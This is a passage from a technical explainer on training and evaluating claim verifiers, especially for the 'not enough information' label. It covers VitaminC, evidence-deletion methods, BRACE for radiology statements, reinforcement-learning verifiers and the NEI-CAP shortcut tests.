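A model given only the claims from real edits scored 50%, the same as always answering Supported. Training on VitaminC also made models rely more on the evidence. When the researchers changed the evidence for FEVER claims so that the correct verdict changed, a small ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86%. Its accuracy on FEVER fell slightly, from 95.1% to 94.2%, but rose from 62.0% to 68.8% on claims that other researchers had written to fool FEVER-trained models.

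VitaminC doesn't replace other training data. The same model trained on VitaminC alone scored only 74.6% on FEVER. Its evidence is always one sentence, so a verifier trained only on VitaminC can't learn to combine passages. It also has far more examples of changed numbers than of, say, changed causes or motives. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) makes use of this by taking 5,227 test pairs from VitaminC in which the label changes only because a number in the evidence changes, but it leaves out all the "not enough information" examples.

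### Removing a phrase from good evidence

VitaminC's insufficient examples depend on what Wikipedia editors happened to add or delete. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make such examples from any claim that its evidence supports or refutes. A program deletes part of the evidence so that the remaining text is still fluent.

It removes either a whole sentence or a part that the grammar doesn't require: a prepositional phrase, a subordinate clause, part of a date, or a number, noun, adjective or adverb that modifies another word. One FEVER claim is that North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978. Its evidence describes North Vietnam as a state in Southeast Asia "which existed from 1945 to 1976". Without that clause, the sentence still reads well but no longer refutes the claim.

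The researchers deleted words rather than replacing them because a new word might itself affect the model's verdict. Deletion should also never turn supporting evidence into refuting evidence. But some deletions leave the evidence sufficient. For example, one claim is that Efraim Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison, and the evidence gives his sentence as four years. Removing "four" doesn't change whether the evidence supports the claim. A program can't reliably tell which deletions make the evidence insufficient, so people had to judge.

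#### What people and models thought was missing

Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer datasets. HoVer consists of multi-hop claims and has only two labels. They kept the test examples that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence, deleted part of the evidence from each, and ran the models again. They then selected 1,000 examples for which all three models still predicted that the evidence was sufficient, 1,000 for which all three now predicted that it was insufficient, and 1,000 on which the models disagreed.

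Three crowdworkers judged whether the remaining text was enough, without using outside knowledge. Their agreement was 0.81 on Fleiss's kappa, higher than for FEVER's labels.

| Models' verdict after the deletion | People: still enough | People: no longer enough |
|---|---|---|
| All three: still enough | 570 | 430 |
| All three: not enough | 28 | 972 |
| Models disagree | 177 | 823 |

People nearly always agreed when all three models found the evidence insufficient, but the models were wrong 43% of the time when all three found it sufficient. These errors were most common when sentences were missing from HoVer evidence. People found the evidence insufficient in 156 of the 200 HoVer cases that all three models had accepted, compared with 49 of 200 when phrases were removed from VitaminC.

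Models detected a missing date most often, in 63% of cases, and a missing adverb least often, in 21%. The order is informative, but we shouldn't expect the same rates on ordinary text, because the researchers chose equal numbers from each row of the table. One claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Removing "heavily" from the evidence still leaves a match for almost every word of the claim, while removing a year leaves a more obvious gap.

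#### Turning the deletions into training data

People had confirmed 972 of the 1,000 unanimous "not enough" verdicts, so the researchers could use models to label new training examples. To train BERT, for instance, they deleted text from the evidence in its training set and kept the result as an insufficient example only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both classified it as insufficient.

They made two more examples from each original by finding the sentence in the source document that shared the most words with the claim. Adding this distractor to the full evidence keeps the original label. Using the distractor alone gives another insufficient example, which should discourage the model from relying on shared words.

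They tried two ways of using the new examples. The simpler was to add them to the training set with their labels. The other used a contrastive loss, which works on the vectors that the model computes for each claim and its evidence. Let *e* be the vector for the original example, *e*⁺ the vector for the version with the added distractor, and *e*ₖ⁻ the vectors for the insufficient versions. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

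L = −log σ(s(*e*, *e*⁺)) − Σₖ log σ(1 − s(*e*, *e*ₖ⁻))

Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors minus a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the original is close to the version that is still sufficient and far from the insufficient ones. Training minimises this loss together with the usual penalty for wrong labels.

These are BERT's Macro-F1 scores on the examples that people had judged:

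| Dataset | Original training | With the contrastive loss | With the examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 59.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| HoVer | 58.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| VitaminC | 58.5 | 62.3 | 72.9 |

The abstract reports a maximum gain of 17.8 points, but the largest gain for a single model in the detailed results is 16.8, for BERT on HoVer. Both methods improved every model's score on these examples. Simply adding the examples worked better than the contrastive loss in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, so a builder could reasonably skip the more complicated method. Scores on the original test sets also rose, by up to 2.6 points.

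The training also made the models rely less on the claim alone. Before it, BERT trained on HoVer failed to answer "not enough" for 36% of claims when given no evidence, and afterwards this fell below 1%. Results were less consistent when the researchers replaced the evidence with evidence for a different claim. On VitaminC, adding the examples raised BERT's accuracy from 70.0% to 80.7% but lowered ALBERT's from 80.7% to 75.7%.

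The filter keeps a deletion only if two other models detect it, so the new training data mostly lacks the kind that all three models missed in 430 cases. People still need to label deletions that only a person would catch, such as many of the missing adverbs. The only new refuted examples are existing ones with a distractor added.

### BRACE: changing only the patient's report

A verifier sometimes has to check a statement against two kinds of text. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that make a statement about a patient's X-ray and cite a medical reference for it. The statement should agree with the radiologist's report on that patient, and the reference should support it. Their method, BRACE, builds training examples that test both requirements.

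Every statement says that one of seven findings is present or absent. One of the findings is cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. For a patient whose report describes a normal heart, BRACE makes these four examples:

| Example type | Statement | Report agrees | Citation supports it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Cardiomegaly is absent | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Contradicted | Cardiomegaly is present | No | Yes | 0 |
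| No support for "present" | Cardiomegaly is present | No | No | 0 |
| No support for "absent" | Cardiomegaly is absent | Yes | No | 0 |

The target is the product λσ, where λ is 1 if the report agrees and σ is 1 if at least one cited sentence supports the statement. Without the contradicted example, the target equals the citation column in every row, so a model could learn the task perfectly without reading the report.

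The contradicted examples also make it possible to pair patients. Suppose two examples both state that cardiomegaly is absent and cite the same sentence, but one patient's report describes a normal heart and the other's an enlarged one. The first example should score higher. A verifier that ignores the report must give both the same score. Ties count as half right, so its accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%.

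#### Where the text came from

The training reports came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one American hospital, and an automatic labeller decided which findings each report described. The citations came from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Two language models judged which Radiopaedia sentences supported each finding being present or absent, but they assigned the same state in only 94 of 1,646 sentence-finding pairs.

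An early version of the training set used only 30 supporting sentences. Verifiers trained on it memorised them and rejected most supported examples that cited new sentences. A third language model therefore wrote more, and the two judges screened them, bringing the total to 500. In some examples, BRACE put an unhelpful sentence next to a supporting one without changing the label, so that verifiers would learn to ignore unhelpful sentences.

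Two radiologists checked samples of the report labels and citations. The labels agreed with each radiologist almost as often as the radiologists agreed with each other. The citations were less reliable. Both radiologists confirmed 75% of the sentences they read that the language model had written, but only 19% of the 43 pairings of a Radiopaedia sentence with a finding that BRACE had selected first. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues repeated the tests using only confirmed sentences, training with contradicted examples still helped verifiers use the report, but the confirmed sentences covered just 5 of the 14 combinations of a finding with "present" or "absent".

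#### Passing the usual test without reading the report

The usual way to test such a verifier is to remove the citation or swap it for another, then check that the verifier's AUROC falls. AUROC is the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen supported example higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. All six verifiers trained without contradicted examples passed this test. So did a simple word-counting program that never received the report. Its AUROC of 0.966 on the MIMIC-CXR test was higher than that of any of the five general language models in the study.

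On MIMIC-CXR, verifiers trained with all of BRACE's examples ranked 90–93% of patient pairs correctly, while those trained without contradicted examples ranked only 50–59% correctly.

The researchers then used statements from MIMIC-CXR reports into which a language model had inserted errors. They set each verifier's threshold to accept 90% of the supported examples in the main test. The figures below are the ranges within each group.

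| Verifiers | Accepted although the report contradicts the statement | Accepted although the citation doesn't support the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with BRACE | 20–31% | 0–39% |
| Trained without contradicted examples | 62–95% | Not compared here |
| General language models, prompted | 23–38% | 78–91% |

In the last column, the report agrees with the statement and only the citation is at fault. On average, verifiers trained with BRACE accepted 24% of the contradicted statements, while those trained without contradicted examples accepted 83%. The second average covers only four of the six verifiers because the other two gave too many tied scores to set a comparable threshold.

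Without any further training, general language models caught contradictions about as well as the BRACE verifiers. They did much worse on citations, although their prompt required the citation to support the statement. Someone who only needs to check statements against the patient's report may therefore not need BRACE.

The verifiers did worse on statements from six systems that write reports from X-rays. Depending on the verifier, those trained with BRACE accepted 27–58% of the contradicted statements, and those trained without contradicted examples accepted 70–99%. Every BRACE training example had a citation, and 8 of the 11 verifiers still accepted most supported statements after the researchers removed the citation. The researchers suggest adding examples with no citation and a target of 0.

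Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues repeated the exercise with food allergens, using recipes in place of patients' reports and Wikipedia in place of Radiopaedia. The resulting verifier accepted 49% of the statements that a recipe contradicted, while word counting accepted 90%. The method carries over to another subject, but a verifier that accepts about half of the contradicted statements is not reliable enough for people with allergies.

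#### From one score to three labels

BRACE's examples distinguish contradicted statements from statements with bad citations, but the verifier outputs only a single score. A doctor can't tell from a low score whether the statement is wrong about the patient or just needs a better source. The builder knows both λ and σ for every training example, so a verifier could be trained to predict them separately.

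Even then, the two values would not map directly onto Supported, Refuted and Insufficient. If the report supports a statement but the citation is irrelevant, BRACE's target is 0. Under the definitions used here, the report and the citation form one evidence set, which supports the statement because the report does. BRACE's rule is stricter because it requires a good citation as well as support for the statement.

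BRACE also assumes that a finding is absent if the report's summary doesn't mention it, so a statement that the finding is present counts as a contradiction. This closed-world assumption is reasonable only if radiologists mention every finding they see. Verifiers trained with BRACE missed these contradictions most often. On MIMIC-CXR, they accepted 24–73% of them, compared with 2–11% of statements that denied a finding in the summary. Some of the accepted statements about unmentioned findings might be better labelled Insufficient.

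### The Acme claim under each method

The claim that Acme's founder was born in France illustrates what each method produces. The added facts are invented. In the last two rows, a company record replaces the patient's report, and a list of cities replaces Radiopaedia.

| Method | Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The founder of Acme was born in France | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city in France. | Supported |
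| FEVER, altered claim | The founder of Acme was born in Belgium | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city in France. | Refuted |
| FEVER, random sentence | The founder of Acme was born in France | The tuba is a brass instrument. | Insufficient |
| FEVER, nearest page | The founder of Acme was born in France | Acme makes umbrellas. | Insufficient |
| VitaminC, edited fact | The founder of Acme was born in France | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city in Belgium. | Refuted |
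| Atanasova and colleagues, phrase removed | The founder of Acme was born in France | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city. | Insufficient |
| Atanasova and colleagues, distractor added | The founder of Acme was born in France | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city in France. Acme has an office in France. | Supported |
| BRACE, first record | The founder of Acme was born in France | Record: Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder. List: Alder is in France. Corin is in Belgium. | Supported |
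| BRACE, second record | The founder of Acme was born in France | Record: Mira founded Acme and was born in Corin. List: Alder is in France. Corin is in Belgium. | Refuted |

A builder could also remove the whole passage about Alder's location. Removing a passage is an easy way to make insufficient examples from multi-hop questions such as those in HotpotQA.

The claim about France appears with all three labels, so a model can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. But the claim about Belgium appears only as Refuted, so a model could learn to reject any mention of Belgium. Pairing the Belgium claim with the edited evidence, which puts Alder in Belgium, adds a Supported example and removes that shortcut.

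The length of the evidence can also reveal the label. Both one-sentence examples are Insufficient, so a model could learn that short evidence is never enough. Adding two more unhelpful sentences to each would fix this. The example with "in France" removed doesn't have this problem, because it still contains three sentences and differs from the original by only two words.

All versions of a claim should go into the same set, either training or test. If they are split between the two, the verifier will be tested on passages it saw in training. FEVER and VitaminC avoid this by keeping everything from one Wikipedia page in the same set, and BRACE by keeping its training and test patients separate.

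Someone should also read a sample of the insufficient examples, because the deleted fact may still appear elsewhere in the evidence. Atanasova and colleagues had people judge 3,000 cases, and in 83 of them the remaining text repeated what the program had deleted. If another passage about Mira called Alder "her French birthplace", the correct label would still be Supported after removing "in France" from the third sentence.

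## Training a verifier and testing what it has learned

With enough labelled examples, a builder can train a verifier by adjusting the weights of a language model that already handles English well until it predicts the labels. This is fairly routine, but it is harder to find out whether the model has learned to judge evidence or has picked up a shortcut from the examples. The usual test scores for the Insufficient label can be badly misleading.

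### From a claim and a passage to a loss

Many small verifiers are cross-encoders, models that take a claim and a passage together as one input text. A cross-encoder can compare each word of the claim with each word of the passage, but it has to run again for every new pair. The retriever built by Lewis and colleagues instead turned questions and chunks into vectors separately, so it could process 21 million chunks in advance.

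The model turns the pair into a vector *h*, and a final layer turns *h* into three scores, one for each label:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b* along with the weights in the rest of the model. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct label *y*:

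L = −ln p(*y*)

Suppose the claim is that Acme's founder was born in France, and the passage about Alder's location is missing. The correct label is Insufficient, but an untrained verifier gives scores of 2 for Supported, 1 for Insufficient and −1 for Refuted. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the loss is −ln 0.260, or about 1.35. The loss would have been lower, at 1.10, if the verifier had given each label a probability of one third, and 0.11 if it had given Insufficient a probability of 0.9.

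The training program then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Here, the change raises the score for Insufficient and lowers the other two, mainly Supported. The program repeats this over many small batches of examples.

### A complete recipe

In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) describe a competition to check climate claims from social media against scientific abstracts. They trained a three-label verifier to score abstracts that no annotator had labelled, and published nearly all of its settings.

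| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting model | DeBERTa-v3-Large, a successor to BERT, already trained on natural language inference |
| Training data | FEVER, VitaminC, HoVer, AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck |
| Training examples | 488,018 |
| Validation examples | 77,843 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 |
| Examples in each update (batch size) | 32 |
| Learning rate, which sets the size of each change | 2 × 10⁻⁶, after a gradual increase over the first 200 updates |
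| Longest input | 320 tokens, or roughly 240 words |
| Version kept | The one with the highest validation accuracy, measured every 2,000 updates |

The best version came after 26,000 updates, about 1.7 passes through the data, and further training did not improve it. Its accuracy was 92.1% and its Macro-F1 was 0.886. F1 was 0.955 for Supported and 0.920 for Refuted, but only 0.782 for "not enough information".

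This recipe chooses the version with the highest accuracy, which favours the common labels. Macro-F1 would give Insufficient equal weight. The limit of 320 tokens cuts off the end of many scientific abstracts, and if the decisive sentence is in the part cut off, the model learns to label insufficient text Supported. HoVer has only two labels, so the builder has to decide which of its "not supported" claims are Refuted. Only about 2,700 of the training examples come from ClimateCheck, so the validation scores mostly measure performance on other subjects.

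The ClimateCheck data is also unbalanced, with 1,399 Supported, 451 Refuted and 1,173 "not enough information" examples in the full training split. Class weights are a common remedy. The program multiplies the loss for each example by a weight for its label, often

*w*ₖ = *N* / (3*n*ₖ)

where *N* is the number of examples and *n*ₖ is the number with label *k*. For these counts, the weights would be 0.72, 2.23 and 0.86, so a mistake on a refuted claim would count about three times as much as one on a supported claim. The weights make the model use a rare label more often. They can't supply variety that the examples lack.

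Abu Ahmad and colleagues set aside a tenth of the ClimateCheck data for validation, keeping the label proportions the same. ClimateCheck pairs many claims with more than one abstract, so matching the proportions alone can leave examples about the same claim in both the training and validation sets. Giving each claim a group number and assigning whole groups to one set would prevent this.

A larger language model can also serve as a verifier. It reads the same input, and the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the names of the three labels. Retraining billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so builders often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each weight matrix *W* unchanged and learn a small correction:

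*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. *B* could have 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Together they contain 128,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*.

### Verifiers trained by reward

Training with cross-entropy requires a correct output for every example. For a verifier that answers at once, the label is enough. But some verifiers search several times and reason about the results before they answer, and there is no single correct sequence of steps for them to copy. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the model make several attempts and rewarding the good ones.

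He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to check claims in up to three searches and return one of the three labels with the evidence for it. Their method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same claim. If an attempt earns reward *R*, and the group has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its advantage is

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The reward is

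*R* = 2*vc* + |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P* ∪ *G*| + *f*

Here *c* is 1 if the label is correct, *P* is the evidence the model cited, *G* is the evidence annotators marked, and *f* is 1 if the output follows the required format. The factor *v* guards against lucky guesses. For a supported or refuted claim, *v* is 1 if the model cited all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough info", *v* is always 1.

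When all three passages for the Acme claim are available, an attempt that answers Supported but cites two of them and a distractor earns 1 for the label, 0.5 for the evidence and 1 for the format, or 2.5 out of a possible 4. If it had cited only one of the three passages, the correct label would have earned nothing. A model that has found half the evidence or less can therefore earn the label reward only on claims where "not enough info" is the correct answer, which is a sensible incentive because a verifier should not guess.

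These are the label accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that He and colleagues trained. The second column of figures is for a version trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning.

| Test set | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7% | 42.7% | 61.1% | 54.8% |
| FEVER | 62.8% | 62.0% | 69.6% | 74.3% |
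| SciFact | 54.4% | 55.6% | 63.4% | 75.0% |
| HoVer | 62.3% | 60.9% | 63.7% | 73.6% |

The two largest gains were on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, which also supplied the training data. Imitation hardly helped on any dataset. He and colleagues suggest that the model copied the form of GPT-4o's reasoning without learning to verify. They also kept only the examples that GPT-4o labelled correctly with exactly the right evidence, about 70% of the total. This filter probably removed many borderline cases.

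The gains were uneven on SciFact, a set of scientific claims written by experts. The trained model got at least 90% of the "not enough info" claims right. Because the test had equal numbers of each label, its overall accuracy of 63.4% means that it labelled at most half of the supported and refuted claims correctly. Some of those errors may be defensible, because if the search missed the decisive abstract, Insufficient is the right verdict on what the model had retrieved. The test still counts that verdict as wrong because the abstract was in the collection.

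Later systems use four labels, with a separate one for conflicting evidence. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) first trained Qwen3-8B on 4,361 records of successful searches, then used reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that the model had got wrong at least once in three tries. A correct verdict earned 1 point, efficient searching up to 0.15 and correct formatting 0.05. Only 556 of the claims were labelled "not enough information", and the learning signal for that label shrank almost to zero during training. This can happen because each attempt is scored relative to others in its group, so if all of them give the same wrong verdict, none gains an advantage for its verdict.

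Wang and colleagues preserved the training signal by multiplying the advantages by 1.5 for "not enough information" and 1.2 for conflicting evidence. Plain reinforcement learning had raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 66.2% to 71.6% but lowered Macro-F1 from 46.5% to 37.8%, as one would expect if the model had neglected the rarer labels. With the label weights and a reward for economical searching, accuracy rose to 75.4% and Macro-F1 to 52.2%. With the label weights but no search reward, Macro-F1 was only 41.4%, so the weights alone don't explain the improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run. *ThinknCheck* also weights the reward by label when training its two-label verifier, counting unsupported claims 3.7 times as much as supported ones.

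Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, instead added rewards for the steps before the verdict. Their system breaks an AVeriTeC claim into questions, searches for answers and chooses a label. It earns these rewards when its questions and answers resemble those written by human fact-checkers. The rewards raised accuracy by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points in four models, to around 70%. Yang and colleagues report overall accuracy but no score for each label. Since 57% of AVeriTeC's training claims are Refuted, a system could do fairly well on such data while rarely recognising insufficient evidence.

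### Changing only the insufficient evidence

A score for the Insufficient label also depends on where the insufficient passages came from. Qiu and colleagues designed a test called NEI-CAP to measure this effect. They made five versions of SciFact that had comparable supported and refuted examples and differed only in the evidence for the "not enough information" claims.

| Kind of insufficient evidence | What the verifier reads | Shortcut it allows |
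|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker meaning "no evidence" | Recognise the marker |
| Position-biased | Sentences from predictable places in a document | Recognise the position or source |
| Random | A passage about something else | Check whether the topic matches |
| Near miss | A passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | Few obvious ones |
| Cited | Text from a paper linked to the claim, without the sentences that settle it | Few obvious ones |

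They trained a separate verifier on each version and tested each one on all five. The verifiers were cross-encoders based on DeBERTa-v3-base, trained with class weights for up to three passes. All versions of a claim stayed in the same split. Each test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 insufficient examples. These are the F1 scores for the insufficient label, averaged over three training runs:

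| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The verifier trained on placeholders scored 1.000 on placeholders but 0.000 on near misses and cited passages, never recognising either as insufficient. RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, both got these scores in all five of their training runs. Training on near misses produced a much lower best score, but the skill carried over to every other kind of evidence. A builder who compared only the scores on matching test data would therefore choose the wrong verifier.

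These verifiers were weak overall. Based on the Macro-F1 figures, the placeholder verifier averaged an F1 of about 0.53 on Supported and Refuted, even when it scored 1.000 on Insufficient, and the verifier trained and tested on cited passages averaged about 0.29 on the same two labels.

#### The cases that people checked

A near miss may in fact support or refute the claim, so two annotators read 250 candidates from the last two groups and found 27 that did. Of the 223 that were insufficient, 195 were closely related enough to count as hard, and 54 of those were in the test split. The next table gives the results on these 54 cases, including those for verifiers trained on mixtures.

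| Trained on | Labelled insufficient | Labelled Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% | 87.0% |
| Position-biased | 0% | 90.7% |
| Random | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Cited | 67.9% | 7.4% |
| Near miss | 69.1% | 14.2% |
| Mixture of the first three | 17.8% | Not reported |
| Mixture of near miss and cited | 77.0% | Not reported |
| Mixture of all five | 91.5% | Not reported |

The placeholder verifier's errors would let a RAG system give unsupported answers. In these errors, its average probability for the correct label was 0.013. In a similar test on HoVer, Qiu and colleagues removed one necessary fact from the evidence for each claim. A verifier trained on placeholders still gave Supported a probability of 98% for the claim that Brett Herron's rugby team competes in two particular tournaments.

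Training on a mix of all five kinds of evidence worked best on the 54 cases, with a recall of 0.915. The same verifier still had an F1 of about 0.90 on each of the three easy kinds and 0.80 on near misses and cited passages. Easy examples are useful because a real retriever sometimes returns nothing or something irrelevant, but they become a problem when they are the only insufficient examples in training.

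### High recall from overusing a label

The correct label for all 54 hard cases is Insufficient. A verifier that always gave that answer would get them all right, so recall on this set can't show whether a verifier is judging the evidence well or just defaulting to one label. Qiu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, first with a prompt alone and then after LoRA training on 831 examples.

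| Qwen2.5-7B | Recall on the 54 hard cases | F1 for insufficient, near misses and cited passages | F1 for Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.963 | 0.793 | 0.532 |
| Trained on placeholders | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.645 |
| Trained on near misses and cited passages | 0.900 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| Trained on all five kinds | 0.856 | 0.817 | 0.795 |

The prompted model has the highest recall, but it labeled 45.3% of the main test examples Insufficient when only 34.5% were. Its F1 on that test implies that more than a quarter of its Insufficient verdicts were wrong. It labeled only 9.3% of the examples Refuted, less than half the true share of 22.6%. Training on all five kinds of evidence made both shares match the true ones almost exactly. This training lowered recall on the hard cases but made the model a better verifier.

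After training on placeholders, the model recognised almost none of the hard cases in any of the five runs, though it had recognised most of them before. Its score on placeholders rose from 0.847 to 1.000, so a team that tested only with such empty evidence would have concluded that training had improved the model.

Another test produced the most extreme overuse of the Insufficient label. The researchers paired each of 114 claims with evidence that settled it and, separately, with insufficient text from the same document. SciBERT trained on position-biased examples recognised all 114 insufficient texts, but it was right on only 0.6% of the evidence that settled the claims because it called nearly everything insufficient. But the same verifier had a recall of 0.007 on the 54 hard cases. Length is one plausible reason for the difference, since the insufficient texts in the paired test were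 mostly one sentence long and the evidence in the hard cases averaged more than 11 sentences.

NEI-CAP gives strong evidence that placeholder training fails, since the effect is very large and appeared in four models. It can't rank the better methods precisely, because it has only 54 cases and each one changes a score by almost two percentage points. Those cases all come from SciFact, and the examples from HoVer and a smaller set from FEVER were not checked by humans. Llama-3.1-8B was excluded because its verdicts changed too much with the order of the labels in the prompt. The models are also small and several years old, and nobody has shown whether a current large model would lose the skill as easily.

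### Prompted judges against trained verifiers

A builder can skip training and prompt a general model to judge the evidence. In one recent comparison, this appeared to work far better than using a ready-made verifier. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested a ready-made DeBERTa verifier and three prompted models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Macro-F1 was 0.316 for DeBERTa, 0.639 for Mistral 7B, 0.720 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.794 for Qwen3 8B. DeBERTa identified only 5% of the claims that lacked enough evidence.

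Most of that failure probably came from how the researchers used DeBERTa's output. DeBERTa read five sentences separately and gave each a probability of supporting, contradicting or being neutral towards the claim. The rule for the final verdict ignored the neutral probabilities and compared only the other two. For one claim, the output was 97% neutral, but support had slightly more of the remaining 3% than contradiction, so the verdict was Supported. The researchers had chosen this rule using 166 claims, none of which had insufficient evidence.

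The test data also exaggerated the difference. Every claim with insufficient evidence came from CliniFact, a set of clinical claims, and every contradicted claim came from SciFact. On the SciFact claims, which the evidence always either supported or contradicted, DeBERTa's accuracy was 74%, within the prompted models' range of 70–78%. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues didn't train DeBERTa on either dataset, so their results don't show how well a verifier trained for the task could perform.

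The ClimateCheck competition offers a better comparison. The organisers' baseline was a DeBERTa verifier, different from the model in the recipe above and trained partly on the competition's own data. It had a weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency, of 0.679. The winning team scored 0.740 by prompting gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which did better than a DeBERTa verifier the team had trained. But another team's prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 0.620, below the baseline. Each system was scored only on the labelled abstracts it had found, so the systems didn't all judge the same pairs.

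Both approaches often labelled insufficient evidence Supported. The baseline did so for 29% of the insufficient abstracts, gpt-oss-120b for 27% and GPT-4o-mini for 48%. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the systems treat partial or weakly relevant evidence as support.

In the OpenFC study, a trained model came out well ahead of a much larger prompted one on familiar datasets, but only slightly ahead on others. These averages compare it with GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own web search:

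| | OpenFC, 8 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on the three datasets used in training | 74.0% | 57.7% |
| Macro-F1 on three other datasets | 52.6% | 51.0% |

Some of the advantage on familiar datasets may come from learning how their annotators apply the labels, which helps only if the builder's own annotators use the same rules. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the systems identify Insufficient cases, because one of the three training datasets has no such label and the researchers excluded the label when they calculated F1 on SciFact. The two systems also used different search tools.

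A prompted model is the better starting point when labelled examples are few or the subject keeps changing. Because a small verifier is much cheaper to run, training one makes sense when there are many claims to check and enough examples from the system's own searches. The trained verifier should still have to beat the prompted model on the same test. GPT-5.4 is the most capable judge in these comparisons, but stronger models are already available, so a prompted model would probably do better now.

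### Checks before trusting a score for Insufficient

Qiu and colleagues recommend several of these checks for any test with an insufficient-evidence label. The others follow from failures described above.

1. Find out how each insufficient example was made, and calculate a separate score for each kind. Report the lowest score as well as the average. The kinds should include passages that the system's own retriever returned and that people judged insufficient.
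2. Have two people read the hard examples without seeing the intended label or the model's verdict. In the NEI-CAP audit, about one candidate in nine turned out to settle the claim.
3. Report precision with recall, and compare how often the verifier uses the label with how often it is correct. The share of insufficient cases labelled Supported needs its own figure, since those are the ones that let unsupported answers through.
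4. Test the same claim with sufficient and insufficient evidence, and count a success only if both verdicts are right. Prompted Qwen2.5-7B managed this for 53.5% of pairs, despite its recall of 0.963 on the hard cases. After training on all five kinds of evidence, it managed 65.4%.
5. Try to predict the label from the length of the evidence, the number of sentences and the words shared with the claim. Such features were enough to separate two kinds of hard example in NEI-CAP with 99.7% accuracy. If a simple program can do this for the labels, the verifier may be doing the same.
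6. For a prompted judge, change the order of the labels in the prompt and run the test again. This changed Llama-3.1-8B's F1 for insufficient evidence by as much as 0.22.
7. Use enough cases. Measuring a recall of about 90% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 insufficient examples.
8. Repeat the whole test after any further training, including on the kinds of evidence that the new training data left out.

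## Combining several passages into one verdict

A retriever usually returns several passages, but a pair verifier reads the claim with only one at a time, so its scores have to be combined into one verdict. The simplest method is pooling, which applies a fixed rule such as taking the highest or average score. Pooling works well when one passage is enough to settle the claim. When the claim depends on several passages, pooling can miss a gap in the evidence or a contradiction, and the verifier usually does better if it reads all the passages together.

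### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose the claim is again that Acme's founder was born in France, and the retriever returns "Mira founded Acme", "Mira was born in Alder" and a third passage. If the third passage is "Alder is a city in France", the claim is Supported. If it is "Dunmere is a city in France", the claim is Insufficient. A pair verifier has no basis for scoring these two passages differently, because the claim names neither city. Any rule that uses only the separate scores must therefore give both evidence sets the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Training the pair verifier better can't fix this, because the information that distinguishes the two cases is in another passage, "Mira was born in Alder".

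Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured how much the second passage matters. He turned questions from HotpotQA into statements containing the correct answer, then had a ready-made entailment model estimate the probability that the text established each statement. The average was 0.10 when the model was given one of the two necessary paragraphs and 0.56 when it was given both. Longer text doesn't explain the increase. In a test where every input had two paragraphs, the average was 0.54 for the two necessary ones and 0.13 when a distractor replaced one of them, even though the inputs with a distractor were longer.

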